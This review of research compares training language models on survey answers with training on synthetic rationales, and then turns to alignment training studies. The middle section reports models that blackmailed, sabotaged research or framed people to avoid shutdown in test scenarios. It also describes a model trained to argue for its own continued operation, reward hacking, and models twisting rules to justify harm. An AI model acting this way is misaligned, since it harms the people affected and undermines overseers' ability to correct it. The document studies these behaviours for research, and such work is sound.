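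Claude's choices could also show whether the reasoning supports the group's actual answer, but Zhang and colleagues report only whether they match the model's answer. If the 1,000 examples are typical, accuracy and consistency together set limits on the share of rationales that support the group's answer. On OpinionQA, that share is between 60 and 71% after training on synthetic reasons, between 43 and 98% after GRPO, and between 33 and 74% for untrained Llama. GRPO raised Llama's accuracy by almost 19 points over the untrained model, but because the last two ranges overlap, the share may not have changed.

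Even the high consistency of the synthetic-reasons model may make its arguments look stronger than they are. A rationale that names the group lets Claude guess the answer from what it knows about liberals or conservatives. The two OpinionQA outputs printed in the paper, both from the GRPO model, open with "As a liberal" and "As a conservative". Removing such phrases before the check would show how well Claude can infer the answer from the argument alone.

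### One model per candidate, party or respondent

Berdoz and colleagues trained a separate model for each of 18 Swiss candidates, 6 German parties and 21 American survey respondents. The prompt describes the model only as the digital twin of a Swiss, German or American voter, without mentioning a party or ideology, so the model can learn its stance only from the training answers. This design therefore tests opinion training more closely than the one in which the prompt names a group.

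Supervised fine-tuning came first, on arguments followed by answers. For the Swiss and American models, another language model wrote the arguments, while the German parties had supplied their own justifications. GRPO followed, with a reward that combines three scores:

$$R = 0.25\,R_{\text{format}} + 0.01\,R_{\text{length}} + R_{\text{correct}}$$

$R_{\text{format}}$ gives one point for each of the four tags that should mark the start and end of the reasoning and the answer. $R_{\text{length}}$ is minus the number of tokens by which the reasoning misses a target length, and $R_{\text{correct}}$ is 1 if the answer matches the survey and 0 otherwise. A correct and well-formatted output that misses the target by 30 tokens gets 1 − 0.3 + 1 = 1.7. A wrong answer with perfect format and length gets 1.0, the same as a correct and well-formatted one that is 100 tokens too long. None of the three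 scores depends on the quality of the reasoning.

The table gives macro-F1 scores, which average over the answer options so that rare answers count as much as common ones. A perfect score is 100. Random guessing gives 50 on the Swiss questions, which have two options, and 33 on the others, which have three.

| Model and training | Swiss candidates | German parties | US respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
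| Llama 3.1 8B, supervised | 63.4 | 49.0 | 42.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GRPO | 55.1 | 37.3 | 34.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, both | 66.9 | 52.5 | 40.7 |
| Qwen3 8B, supervised | 61.1 | 42.9 | 35.1 |
| Qwen3 8B, GRPO | 60.6 | 31.4 | 31.5 |
| Qwen3 8B, both | 65.1 | 49.4 | 38.4 |
| Magistral 24B, supervised | 67.6 | 51.9 | 39.2 |
| Magistral 24B, GRPO | 60.6 | 51.0 | 43.8 |
| Magistral 24B, both | 70.7 | 53.2 | 45.4 |

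Combining supervised fine-tuning with GRPO gave the best score in eight of the nine comparisons. The exception is Llama on the American respondents, where adding GRPO lowered the score from 42.8 to 40.7. Plain accuracy hardly changed, going from 58.8% to 59.2%. The "neutral" answers seem to be responsible, because when those items are excluded, adding GRPO raises accuracy from 62.5% to 71.4%. Neutral answers can mean uncertainty, reluctance to answer or a real middle position, and Berdoz and colleagues found them the hardest to predict.

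The gains from GRPO are small relative to the size of the tests. The Swiss test has 216 answers, 12 for each candidate. Llama's accuracy on it rose from 67.2 to 70.5%, or about seven more correct answers. Berdoz and colleagues averaged over eight rounds of sampling from the same trained models, so their significance tests don't account for variation from retraining or from choosing other questions.

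Berdoz and colleagues report no supervised fine-tuning on answers alone. Their supervised models learned arguments and answers together. The models trained only with GRPO saw no example arguments, but they still reason before they answer. The paper doesn't describe the texts used to train the remaining baseline, ORPO, which is the method Stammbach and colleagues used on candidates' comments. The title, *Reasoning Boosts Opinion Alignment in LLMs*, is therefore stronger than the evidence. The experiments show that GRPO usually improves a model that has already learned from arguments, but they don't show that a model trained on arguments beats one trained on bare answers.

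GRPO alone did worse than supervised fine-tuning in eight of the nine comparisons, possibly because it can only reward answers the model already writes. If Llama nearly always argues for the left-leaning option on some issue, a model being trained to answer like a right-leaning respondent will rarely produce an answer to reward. Supervised fine-tuning can supply such answers directly, so it might keep some of its advantage even if its examples contained no arguments.

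### What the arguments contribute

One experiment by Berdoz and colleagues isolates the effect of the arguments. For the Swiss candidates, they replaced the usual synthetic arguments with two slanted sets, one progressive and one conservative. In each set, the language model argued both for and against each proposal from the assigned political perspective. Someone who opposes a new tax for conservative reasons could therefore be given a progressive argument against it.

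The progressive arguments strongly lowered the scores of the right-leaning candidates' models but didn't reliably raise those of the left-leaning candidates' models. The conservative arguments lowered the left-leaning models' scores by less, and they didn't reliably help the right-leaning models either. Since the final stage of training was the same, the arguments must have influenced the models' answers to new questions.

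The change in picked answers is some of the best evidence in these studies that rationales teach more than writing style, since a pure style effect would have left the answers mostly unchanged. The effect was mostly harmful, however. An argument from the wrong side seems to connect a candidate's answer to values the candidate doesn't hold, and the model then applies those values to new questions. Arguments from the candidate's own side added little, perhaps because the answers already conveyed much the same information.

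Berdoz and colleagues also trained models on reversed answers, changing every candidate's "yes" to "no" and vice versa. If Llama's own leaning were the only obstacle, right-leaning candidates would have become as easy to imitate as left-leaning ones had been. The right-leaning candidates' scores improved, but not to that level, and the left-leaning candidates' scores fell. Berdoz and colleagues leave the explanation to further research, but suggest that left-leaning sets of answers may be intrinsically easier to model. If so, adding rationales wouldn't solve the problem.

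These models' written reasoning shows both kinds of change. The right-leaning American's model, whose answer changed to accepting unequal chances in life, still wrote about opportunity, but it now began with the claim that some inequality is needed to encourage hard work. A reader would recognise the new position from that opening, though the rest of the reasoning would suit either side.

The model of the SPD, a German centre-left party, supported social spending by listing specific commitments, including free childcare up to the age of ten. These details probably came from the party's own justifications in the training data. A synthetic argument written for a generic voter would be very unlikely to include them.

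Some other outputs include irrelevant or implausible reasons. Asked whether legalising same-sex marriage is a good thing, one model began with the equality of couples, then called for more areas free of prostitution, and answered yes. A model of a left-wing Swiss politician opposed new nuclear power plants because they might help to spread nuclear weapons. This argument supports the answer, but a Swiss politician would be unlikely to make it. Berdoz and colleagues describe most of the reasoning as relevant and consistent, but don't report how often it fails.

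### The same answers with and without reasoning

*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) has the most direct comparison of bare answers with answers preceded by rationales. It uses OpinionQA questions on which two groups' most common answers fall on opposite sides of the scale. There are 200 such questions comparing Democrats with Republicans, 156 comparing people with more and less education, and 104 comparing evangelical Protestants with everyone else.

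Liu and colleagues trained on half of each question set, after a language model had rewritten every question in 25 ways. They call the questions in the training half covered and the rest uncovered. They varied the share of training answers that came from the first group from 0 to 100% in steps of ten points. The training doesn't specify whose answer to give, so the mixture shapes the model's default stance. They trained versions of Llama, Qwen and OLMo with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using supervised fine-tuning alone or followed by DPO, GRPO or both.

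In the version with reasoning, the questions, answers and mixtures stayed the same, but GPT-5.4 wrote 60 to 120 words of first-person reasoning for each answer. It was given the option to support and told not to name it. The trained model learned to produce the reasoning before the answer. Liu and colleagues checked that the reasoning for the two groups was similar in length and used hedging words such as "perhaps" about equally often, so a difference in style is unlikely to explain a difference in stance.

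Their main measure is the agreement score:

$$\text{Agr} = \frac{n_1}{n_1 + n_2}$$

$n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of test questions on which the model gives the most common answer of the first and second group, respectively. A score of 0.5 means that the model gives each group's most common answer equally often.

Training on bare answers exaggerated the mixture on covered questions. For example, a model trained with 70% Democratic answers gave Democratic answers to more than 70% of them. Averaged over all mixtures, the agreement score on covered party questions was about 35 points from an even split, compared with 27 for a model that reproduced each mixture exactly. Training on bare answers also shifted answers to uncovered questions, but less strongly. The distance there was 19 to 26 points when the groups were defined by party and 9 to 14 when they were defined by education.

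Adding reasoning kept the agreement scores on covered questions close to the mixture. On uncovered questions, it weakened the model's learned preference, although that preference still grew with the group's share of the training data. If rationales helped a model extend a stance to new issues, they should have strengthened the preference on uncovered questions.

A possible reason is that training on a bare letter teaches the model only to answer like a Democrat or like a Republican, a habit that applies to any political question. A model that reasons first brings up considerations about the particular issue, and its earlier training contains good arguments for both sides. The opening words of the reasoning may then depend more on the issue than on the learned preference.

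Answers that stay close to the mixture would suit a developer who wants a model to reproduce a divided public, but not a party that wants its model to defend its line on a new issue. The comparison also doesn't show whether training with reasoning changed the choices the models make without reasoning first, because Liu and colleagues always let those models reason before answering.

Their supervised fine-tuning also includes the question's tokens in the loss, unlike most training code. The answer therefore has a small weight even without reasoning, so adding reasoning lowered that weight by a smaller factor than it would if the loss covered only the response. The reasoning probably still made the answer harder to learn, but this dilution may not be the only cause of the difference between the two arms.

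When GRPO was the last training stage, it produced less exaggeration than supervised fine-tuning or DPO. But for some models that started out one-sided, training that included GRPO could not restore an even split with any mixture, although a second round of supervised fine-tuning always could. Liu and colleagues point out that GRPO learns less when most sampled answers agree, as they do with a one-sided model. Developers who want to change an existing stance with GRPO would therefore do better to start with supervised examples of the new side.

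Liu and colleagues also had Llama models with learned preferences answer pronoun puzzles, knowledge questions and maths problems, none of which asked for an opinion. Smaller models trained on these answers picked up the preferences, whichever kind of question they had trained on. Model-written rationales for opinion data contain far more text than answer letters alone, and the leanings of the model that wrote them could spread to the trained model in the same way. Nobody has measured this for rationales, but it's a reason to compare rationales written by more than one model.

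### Rationales and distance from the training data

Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) made the same kind of comparison in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, using 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments. Each example describes a participant and what the researchers showed them, and the model predicts the participant's answer, which is either a number on a scale or yes or no. For the version with reasoning, GPT-4o-mini saw the real answer and wrote up to five sentences as if predicting it without knowing it.

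These sentences include motives that nobody recorded. One participant described as very conservative gave an electric car the lowest rating on a five-point scale. GPT-4o-mini's synthetic reasoning attributed the rating to a preference for fossil fuels, the price, doubts about climate change and the needs of a family of four. Any of these may be right, but the participant provided only a number. A model trained on such explanations learns what GPT-4o-mini assumes about conservatives.

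Kolluri and colleagues measured accuracy and distribution distance. Accuracy is 100% minus the average error as a share of the scale. Distribution distance is the gap between predicted and human answers, which Suh and colleagues also measured. A lower distance is better. The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B on three kinds of held-out data.

| Held out of training | Accuracy, answers only | Accuracy, with reasoning | Distance, answers only | Distance, with reasoning |
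|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole experiments | 69.1 | 67.5 | 0.153 | 0.165 |
| Some conditions of known experiments | 74.2 | 71.9 | 0.077 | 0.063 |
| Some questions of known experiments | 71.7 | 69.9 | 0.125 | 0.114 |

Reasoning lowered accuracy in every case. It improved the match with the spread of human answers within familiar experiments but worsened it for new ones, and a larger Qwen model showed the same pattern on the new experiments. These are single training runs, so a difference of 0.01 in distance may not mean much. Still, the rationales stopped helping on the experiments furthest from the training data, where they would have to help if they taught something more general than the answers.

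The improvement on familiar experiments may occur because a model that writes different reasoning each time probably gives more varied answers, as a group of people does. Varied answers match the spread of a group's answers better but tend to be further from any one person's answer, which would explain why accuracy fell in the same tests.

### Which steps of transfer these experiments test

All four studies mainly test the first step, which is answering unseen questions in a familiar format. Liu and colleagues' covered questions are an easier test, because they are reworded versions of training questions. The German models face a slightly harder test. Berdoz and colleagues trained them on Wahl-O-Mat theses and tested them on 30 statements from EU&I, a different voting advice questionnaire, but converted both to the same three answers, so the format stayed the same. Kolluri and colleagues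 include scales of various lengths, but the training data contains such scales too.

Synthetic rationales have mostly done no better than bare answers, and often worse. They lowered accuracy on unseen questions for both models that Zhang and colleagues trained on OpinionQA. They also weakened the learned preference on uncovered questions and lowered accuracy on new experiments. Kang and colleagues, who trained on arguments separately, found no average gain on opinions. Short reasons from Value Kaleidoscope and GRPO both did better, but the Value Kaleidoscope reasons came with a task about weighing values, and GRPO doesn't train on written rationales.

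The reasoning these models write is a short piece of prose on an unseen question, so the experiments come close to the third step, a short free answer. But the model is given the options before it writes and must pick one. Nobody has checked whether the reasoning takes the trained side. Zhang and colleagues came closest, since Claude's reading of each rationale could be compared with the group's actual answer as easily as with the model's.

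No published study appears to have trained a model on the same survey answers with and without rationales and then scored which side its essays take. Kolluri and colleagues say they didn't evaluate open-ended questions.

The models of Liu and colleagues would suit such a test because they come in matched versions, with and without reasoning, at eleven mixtures of training data. Researchers could ask every version for essays on the issues not covered in training and have a judge label which side each essay takes. If the training affects free writing, the share of essays on the Democratic side should rise with the share of Democratic answers in the data. If rationales help, it should rise more steeply in the versions trained with reasoning. If rationales change only how the models argue, the essays would read differently but the share would rise equally steeply in both versions.

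The judge should see only the essay, not any reasoning the model writes first, because the model practised that format in training. Base models trained only on survey items may also struggle to write an essay and end with an option number instead. Researchers could start from models that already follow instructions, since Liu and colleagues repeated their main analysis on such models and found the same exaggeration with bare answers.

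## Training on reasons for values and conduct

Two studies from May 2026 compared training on demonstrations (examples of the wanted behaviour) with training that also gives reasons for that behaviour. One is from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the other is from its fellowship programme. Survey researchers can score the option a model picks, but developers who train a model's conduct have to look at what it does. In the studies' main tests, the models read emails, used software tools and decided for themselves how to act.

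### Refusing to blackmail, with and without ethical reasoning

The tests grew out of earlier work in which Anthropic put 16 models from several developers into invented workplace scenarios. Models that normally refuse harmful requests sometimes blackmailed someone to avoid being shut down, and Claude Opus 4 did so 96% of the time.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to train Claude Sonnet 4 not to pursue goals unethically. They tested it on three honeypots, scenarios that give the model a goal and an unethical way to reach it. The unethical options were blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Before the extra training, Sonnet 4 took the unethical option 22% of the time, averaged across the three honeypots.

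They then had Claude generate many similar scenarios, sampled responses and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model resisted the temptation. Fine-tuning on these 30 million tokens only reduced the rate to 15%, although every example showed the right decision in a scenario much like the test.

For the next dataset, they added instructions to the system prompt, the text that a developer places before a conversation. The best version told the model to think carefully about the role of AI agents, oppose deception, object openly to unjust rules and leave final decisions to humans. They deleted the instructions before training and again kept only the transcripts in which the model resisted. The rate fell to about 3%.

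The technical post describes sampling new responses for this step. Anthropic's shorter account, *Teaching Claude why*, instead describes rewriting the responses to include deliberation about values and ethics, which suggests that the responses were otherwise the same. A model told to object openly may also act differently, for example by writing to a manager, and the filter checked only that it didn't do what the scenario tempted it to do.

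The plain responses also contained reasons. In one, a system that assesses damaged ships discusses vessel safety at length, then refuses to sabotage a rival because doing so would compromise its integrity. In the example with added instructions, the model lists its ethical obligations, says that altering the data would be falsification, and plans to challenge the flawed criterion through proper channels. The drop from 15% to 3% therefore reflects more reasoning about ethics, plus whatever else the instructions changed. The amount of data probably doesn't explain the drop, because Kutasov and colleagues got similar results when they repeated some of the measurements with 8,000 transcripts in every dataset.

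### Advice for someone else's dilemma

Training on scenarios that resemble a test can improve a model's result on that test but little else. Kutasov and colleagues found that this training did not reduce misbehaviour on a separate automated assessment covering a wider range of situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such scenarios in its training, almost never blackmailed anyone but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

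They therefore built a "difficult advice" dataset, in which the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks how much of the network the automated defences should be able to affect without human approval. The response explains what to learn from an earlier outage, suggests a tiered system and leaves the exact limit to the people responsible for the grid.

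| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Rate on the three honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Refusals in similar scenarios | 30 million | 15% |
| Refusals sampled under ethical instructions | 30 million | 3% |
| The same method with more data | 85 million | 1% |
| Difficult advice | 3 million | about 1% |

The last figure is an inference from the post's ablations, in which Kutasov and colleagues removed one step of the data pipeline at a time. Their summary gives the rate as zero. With either figure, the advice data matched the largest honeypot dataset using a twenty-eighth of the tokens. The model trained on the advice data also had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour on an older version of the automated assessment, ahead of the models trained on either size of honeypot dataset.

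An ablation of the pipeline's last step is informative about reasons. In that step, Claude reread each transcript alongside the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's description of the character and values it wants Claude to have, and rewrote the response to fit. Without this step, the honeypot rate was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training. The unrewritten responses already came from a model told to follow the constitution, so adding instructions did much less here than it had for the honeypots.

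Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons matter more than the actions. Their results make this plausible, but neither of their comparisons holds the actions fixed, and the rewriting could have changed the advice as well as the reasons for it.

### A small test that held the advice fixed

*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (De la Fuente and Conmy, 2026) came closer to holding the actions fixed, using Qwen models with 4 billion parameters. In one experiment, GPT-4.1 answered 500 everyday questions that involve animals, then rewrote its answers to make the concern for animal welfare more explicit. A third, "stripped" version kept the rewritten answer's recommendations but replaced the moral reasons with practical ones. For a question about whether to kill a harmless spider, the rewritten answer recommends moving it outdoors because spiders may have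 experiences that matter morally, while the stripped answer recommends the same because it avoids mess.

A judge model then scored the trained models' replies to 200 new prompts for concern about animal welfare, on a scale from 0 to 5. The models trained on moral reasons scored higher than both the untrained model and the model trained on stripped answers. However, a reply that mentions suffering scores higher than one that mentions mess, even if both recommend the same thing. The scores therefore show that the models also used moral reasons on new prompts, but not whether their advice changed.

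In a second experiment, closer to conduct, De la Fuente and Conmy trained a model to argue for its own continued operation, then had another model question it for up to eight turns in each of 36 scenarios about shutdown or replacement. In one scenario, it was a university help-desk assistant during an account migration. The user repeatedly asked for a short incident note, but the model kept recommending that it stay available. Training on the most explicit reasons produced the strongest self-preservation. The stripped answers still argued for continued operation, on grounds such as disruption to users, so the experiment compared stronger reasons with weaker ones.

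De la Fuente and Conmy's simplest experiment shows how easily an effect can be wrongly attributed to a stated reason. They trained a model on 150 maths problems with boxed final answers, then tested whether it would also box its answers to other kinds of questions. It did so 10% of the time. When each training answer opened with the sentence "I always put my final answer in" a box, this rose to 94.5%. But a neutral opening sentence, which said only that the question came from a larger set of problems, raised it to 62.5%, and other neutral sentences raised it to between 21.5% and 44.5%. De la Fuente and Conmy can't explain this. The sentence about boxes also states a rule without giving a reason for it. An experiment that adds rationales to survey answers would need a similar control, with added text that gives no reason for the answer.

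The results also depend on which model writes the reasons. For both animal welfare and self-preservation, rewrites by GPT-4.1 produced a stronger trait than rewrites by the small model itself, but they reduced the small model's general ability more. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the model scored about 73% before fine-tuning. Models trained on rewrites by GPT-4.1 or another outside model scored 57 to 60%, and models trained on their own rewrites scored 67 to 69%. Most synthetic rationales for survey data also come from a different, larger model.

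### Explanations before demonstrations

In all these experiments the reasons are part of the training example. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) instead puts them in separate documents that the model is trained on first. A model spec is a developer's description of how a model should behave. Midtraining comes after the general training on a large body of text and before fine-tuning on conversations. Here it used machine-written documents, such as memos, blog posts and case studies, that discuss the spec from many angles.

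Their toy experiment used preferences about cheese:

1. They wrote two specs that contain the same cheese preferences but explain them differently. One says that the model values affordable and accessible things, and the other that it values things associated with American culture.
2. They trained one copy of the Llama 3.1 8B base model on documents about the first spec and another copy on documents about the second.
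3. They fine-tuned both copies on identical conversations in which the assistant states its cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie.
4. They tested both copies on subjects that the cheese conversations did not cover.

The first copy preferred cheaper items in areas such as art, transport and fashion. The second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The cheese preferences alone fit either value, and the documents explained which one was behind them.

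The documents didn't produce this shift alone. Control models trained on the documents and then given general instruction training, without the cheese conversations, moved less towards the value in their spec. Li and colleagues ran the experiment with four random seeds. They counted how often each model expressed a preference or opinion that fits the value, so the experiment doesn't show how a model would argue in an essay.

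Documents have to present the behaviour as a consequence of the value, not merely mention the two together, according to *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why*, The Decoder's news report on the study.

Li and colleagues then tested conduct in scenarios like Anthropic's, in which an AI agent that handles a company's email discovers that it may be replaced. Their spec explained why fear of termination distorts judgement and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The fine-tuning examples were short conversations with no tools or threats. Training on documents and then fine-tuning cut the rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5% for Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% for Qwen3-32B.

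Li and colleagues also compared putting the reasons in documents with putting them in the conversations. Fine-tuning without the documents, on conversations in which the model reasons before it replies, left the rates at 48% and 14%. Training on documents and then on conversations without written reasoning gave lower rates on both models. But when they increased the fine-tuning set to as many as 80,000 examples, conversations with reasoning eventually did about as well on Qwen3-32B as the same conversations preceded by documents, with both rates close to zero. Each point in that comparison comes from one training run.

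Another experiment tested whether explanations help because they give reasons or because they add text. It compared three specs that shared the same five rules. The first gave only the rules, the second added the values behind each rule, and the third added detailed subrules until it was as long as the second. Both longer specs reduced harmful behaviour compared with the bare rules. Explaining the values had the clearest advantage in reducing how often a model twisted its own rules to justify harm. For Qwen2.5, the rate was 20% with bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with explained values. For Qwen3, the rates were 6%, 2% and 0%. So some of the gain came from more detailed rules, but explanations seem to have made the models less likely to twist the rules.

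### When the examples contradict the explanation

The cheese conversations all fit both explanations. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a few examples don't. In their invented world, the model assigns crews to trading voyages. One set of documents describes dispatchers who follow a charter with rules for choosing crews, and another describes dispatchers who maximise profit by picking the cheapest crew. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a 110-billion-parameter model, on 190 million tokens of one set or the other, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments in which both motives lead to the same crew.

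On new voyages where the motives conflict, the model trained on text about the charter picked the charter's crew 90% of the time, and the model trained on text about profit picked the cheapest crew 92% of the time. A model trained on neither set picked the charter's crew 37% of the time and the cheapest 55%. This reproduces the cheese result with a much larger model, and the test again measured choices.

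Baines and colleagues then replaced 164 (2%) of the fine-tuning assignments with ones that favour the cheapest crew over the charter's. The charter model's rate fell from 90% to 13%. But it still answered questions about the charter correctly, recited the charter when asked how it chose crews, and stated a preference for rules over profit about as often as before.

This applies directly to bare-answer training, because the replies in the fine-tuning data named the chosen crews without giving reasons. As with Jo's survey letters, training on choices changed what the model chose but left what it wrote about its values largely unchanged. The evidence is stronger here because Baines and colleagues scored the model's answers in conversation and the change in its choices was very large. Adding a phrase to the training replies, such as a sign-off saying that the assignment followed the charter,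 had no strong effect, but such a phrase is a label and much shorter than an argument.

They found other limits that matter for rationales:

- *Rules without demonstrations.* When the fine-tuning examples all followed the charter but covered only five of its seven rules, GLM-4.5-Air followed the other two 53% of the time, compared with 19% without the charter documents. For a Gemma model with 27 billion parameters, the figures were 37% and 26%.
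- *Descriptions without worked examples.* A smaller Gemma model picked the charter's crew 65% of the time after reading the usual documents, many of which show dispatchers applying the rules. When Baines and colleagues replaced these with general descriptions, the rate was 37%, and without charter documents it was 22%.
- *Reinforcement learning.* After GRPO without written reasoning, only a small effect of the documents remained. A version that reasoned before choosing often used ideas from the charter to narrow down the crews, sometimes quoting its wording, then picked the cheapest crew anyway.

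Most of these figures come from one training run each, and the setting is simple and artificial. Baines and colleagues also acknowledge that AI companies may have better methods than the public ones they copied.

*Shallow Beliefs*, by Jose and Stastny (2026), reports a similar split between what a model writes and what it does. They trained models on documents that present reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) as acceptable, aiming to stop models that later learn to reward hack from misbehaving in other ways. The models described reward hacking more favourably, but still misbehaved broadly after learning to do it. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can steer later learning when they insert a new association, but do not easily override an existing one.

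Further training can also weaken the effect. De la Fuente and Conmy continued training two of the Qwen3-32B models that Li and colleagues had released, using harmless general instructions. At its worst point, the model trained only on conversations had lost 88% of its improvement on the email-agent scenarios, while the one trained on the documents first had lost 39%. These are also single runs, but they suggest that explanations help a behaviour last.

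### How far this carries over to opinions

The cheese experiment is the closest of these to opinion training, and it supports the first hypothesis about rationales. An explanation changed the political positions a model took after fine-tuning on data with no political content. In survey experiments, however, synthetic rationales often did worse than bare answers. Several differences between the two lines of work could explain the contrast.

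The amount of text may be part of the explanation, but it can't be all of it. If each of a German party's 760 or so training answers came with a 100-token reason, the reasons would total 76,000 tokens, about a fortieth of the difficult advice dataset. That could easily be too little. But the synthetic reasons in Zhang and colleagues' survey data totaled between 8 and 15 million tokens, and accuracy still fell. Variety may matter more. The advice dataset covers copyright disputes, power grids and many other dilemmas, while a survey rationale nearly always ends in a choice from a short list.

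The effect of rationales probably also depends on whose reasons they give. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude on reasons in its own voice, and it misbehaved more often when they gave the AI in a honeypot scenario a different name. Their models also gave different answers to "what do you think" and "what does Claude think", even after training on documents about Claude's values. A rationale that opens with "As a conservative" ties the reasons to a character the model is only simulating, so there is little reason to expect the stance to appear in essays that don't mention conservatives. Berdoz and colleagues' models are a better match for the Anthropic work, because they were trained for single parties or candidates with no party or ideology in the prompt.

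The best place for the explanation is harder to judge. Adilazuarda and colleagues added Wikipedia articles to survey answers, with little benefit, but those articles describe a culture without explaining why its people answer as they do. If The Decoder's account of midtraining is right, midtraining documents need that explanation to work. A fairer test would train a model first on documents that explain why a party holds each of its positions, then on the party's bare answers.

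The effect of reasons also depends on whether they agree with what a model has already learned. A model trained on human writing has presumably read far more condemnations of blackmail than defences of it, and the difficult advice examples may work by getting the model to apply values it already has to new situations. Cheese preferences and invented charters also conflict little with what a model has learned. Abortion and immigration would be different, since most models already lean one way on such issues. Jose and Stastny's result suggests that explanations for the opposite side would have less effect there, or unpredictable effects.

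Even when a model adopts a reason from its training, the reason's wording may not show which of the model's other opinions will change. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026), Liu, Bhatia and colleagues trained models on one value at a time and measured how this changed the models' actions in scenarios where two other values conflict. Similarity between the values' written descriptions barely predicted these side effects (a correlation of 0.05), while similarity between the models' internal activations as they applied each value predicted them better (0.45). So a party that trains a model on fairness arguments about taxes can't tell from the word "fairness" how the model's position on, say, school selection will change.

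The source of the evidence also calls for some caution, because the largest effects come from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, and three researchers, Kutasov, Price and Marks, worked on both studies. The other tests used small models or invented settings. They reproduced the basic effect, but it was easier to undo. None was an attempt to reproduce the difficult advice result at its original scale.

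Real opinions are inconsistent, which is perhaps the most serious obstacle. Every cheese preference fitted the explanation, and so did every crew assignment until Baines and colleagues changed 2% of them. A party's answers reflect coalitions, regional interests and old promises, so some will contradict the principles in its justifications. If a few exceptions have a similar effect on opinions, a party's model could keep stating the party's principles in conversation while picking answers that those principles don't support.

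## Telling a changed stance from a learned way of arguing

A model could please a party by writing forceful essays in the party's own language while taking the same sides as before, as the second hypothesis about rationales predicts. To test that hypothesis, researchers need to know whether a gain remains when they replace the reasons with text that gives none, and whether a model that writes differently has also changed sides.

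### Gains from words that give no reasons

Shah, Cogill and colleagues (2025), in *Regularization Through Reasoning*, trained Mistral-7B to rate conversations on a five-point scale for naturalness, comprehensiveness and staying on topic. Each of six public datasets supplied 10,000 conversations for training and 5,000 for testing. Three language models rated every conversation under four prompts and explained each rating. Shah and colleagues averaged the 12 ratings, and one model merged the 12 explanations into one. In all 18 combinations of dataset and criterion, training with explanations gave a lower loss on the test ratings than training on ratings alone.

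They then mixed the six datasets and replaced the explanations with random words. The table shows the mean squared error on naturalness ratings (lower is better), averaged here over the seven test sets.

| Text added to each rating in training | Error |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0179 |
| Random dictionary words | 0.0168 |
| Random words from all the explanations | 0.0154 |
| Random words from explanations of the same rating | 0.0150 |
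| The real explanations | 0.0124 |

Random words from explanations of the same rating gave about half the improvement that the real explanations gave. Dictionary words gave about a fifth, and on several test sets they did no better than ratings alone.

The explanations probably help by slowing memorisation. Models trained on ratings alone often began to overfit after one pass through the data, so their test loss rose, while the test loss of models trained with explanations stayed stable. With explanations added, the answer has only a small weight in the loss. This is a drawback when a model has had too little training, but it may protect a model that would otherwise memorise its labels.

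Vocabulary seems to matter too, since words from the explanations worked better than dictionary words. A word like "robotic" mostly appears in explanations of low naturalness ratings, so it can help the model predict the rating even when the words are out of order. The argument itself may matter less than one would expect, since explanations of how confident the rater was worked about as well as explanations of the rating.

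These figures come from one pass of training on one kind of rating, and the real explanations did best on every test set. Still, they weaken the common inference that a model has learned from the arguments if it picks a party's answers more accurately after training with rationales. It may instead have learned from words such as "handout" or "dignity", which reveal a side much as "robotic" reveals a low rating.

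### When rationales help and when they distract

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, tested rationales on 18 datasets. They had GPT-3.5 write the rationales and kept only those that led to the correct answer. They trained LLaMA-2-7B on 20,000 examples per dataset, once with the rationale before the answer and once with the answer alone.

Rationales raised accuracy by more than 40 points on all four sets of maths problems and also helped on two sets of science questions. But accuracy fell on 11 of the 18 datasets. On one, where the task is to judge whether two questions mean the same thing, it fell by 9.2 points, or by 4.7 after a search for better training settings. Rationales still hurt performance on some tasks when Zhu and colleagues changed the model, the prompts or the writer of the rationales.

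They found that rationales help most on tasks that are hard for a model trained on answers alone, and fitted a line to this relationship:

$$\Delta\text{Acc} = 0.673 - 0.803\,\text{Acc}_{\text{answers only}}$$

The paper prints a plus sign in front of 0.803, but only a minus sign fits the results, since a plus sign would predict huge gains on every task. With the minus sign, the line crosses zero at an accuracy of about 84%, above which rationales should hurt performance.

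The formula fails on opinion data. Llama trained on OpinionQA answers alone scored 67.7%, so the formula predicts a gain of about 13 points from rationales, but Zhang and colleagues measured a loss of 1.9 points. Models usually score low on maths problems because they skip steps they could have written down, but they may score low on survey items only because the group's most common answer is hard to guess, which writing more won't fix.

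Zhu and colleagues also examined 100 questions that the model trained with rationales got wrong and the other model got right. The reasoning was illogical in 57 cases, missed the point in 18, and repeated the question in 23. In one case, the model had to name the topic of a question asking what position Willie Davis played in baseball. It wrote that the question was about a position and chose "entity" instead of the correct "human being". The answer contradicted the reasoning in only 2 of the 100 cases, so almost all the errors came from the rationales.

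To check whether the extra text alone did the harm, they replaced each rationale with a sequence of numbered placeholder tokens as long as the dataset's average rationale. On the three datasets they tried, accuracy returned to about the level of training on answers alone, and they conclude that the content of the rationales had lowered accuracy. That is plausible, but a fixed sequence is easy to predict, so its loss soon drops to almost zero and it then hardly affects the model's parameters. Real sentences keep producing updates that compete with the answer's. The test therefore rules out length and format as causes, but doesn't fully rule out dilution.

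Rationales did more for reliability, which Zhu and colleagues measured as calibration. If a model is well calibrated, answers it gives with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. They sampled ten answers to each question, took the most common one as the model's answer and treated its share as the model's confidence. Then they sorted the answers into ten bins by confidence and calculated the expected calibration error:

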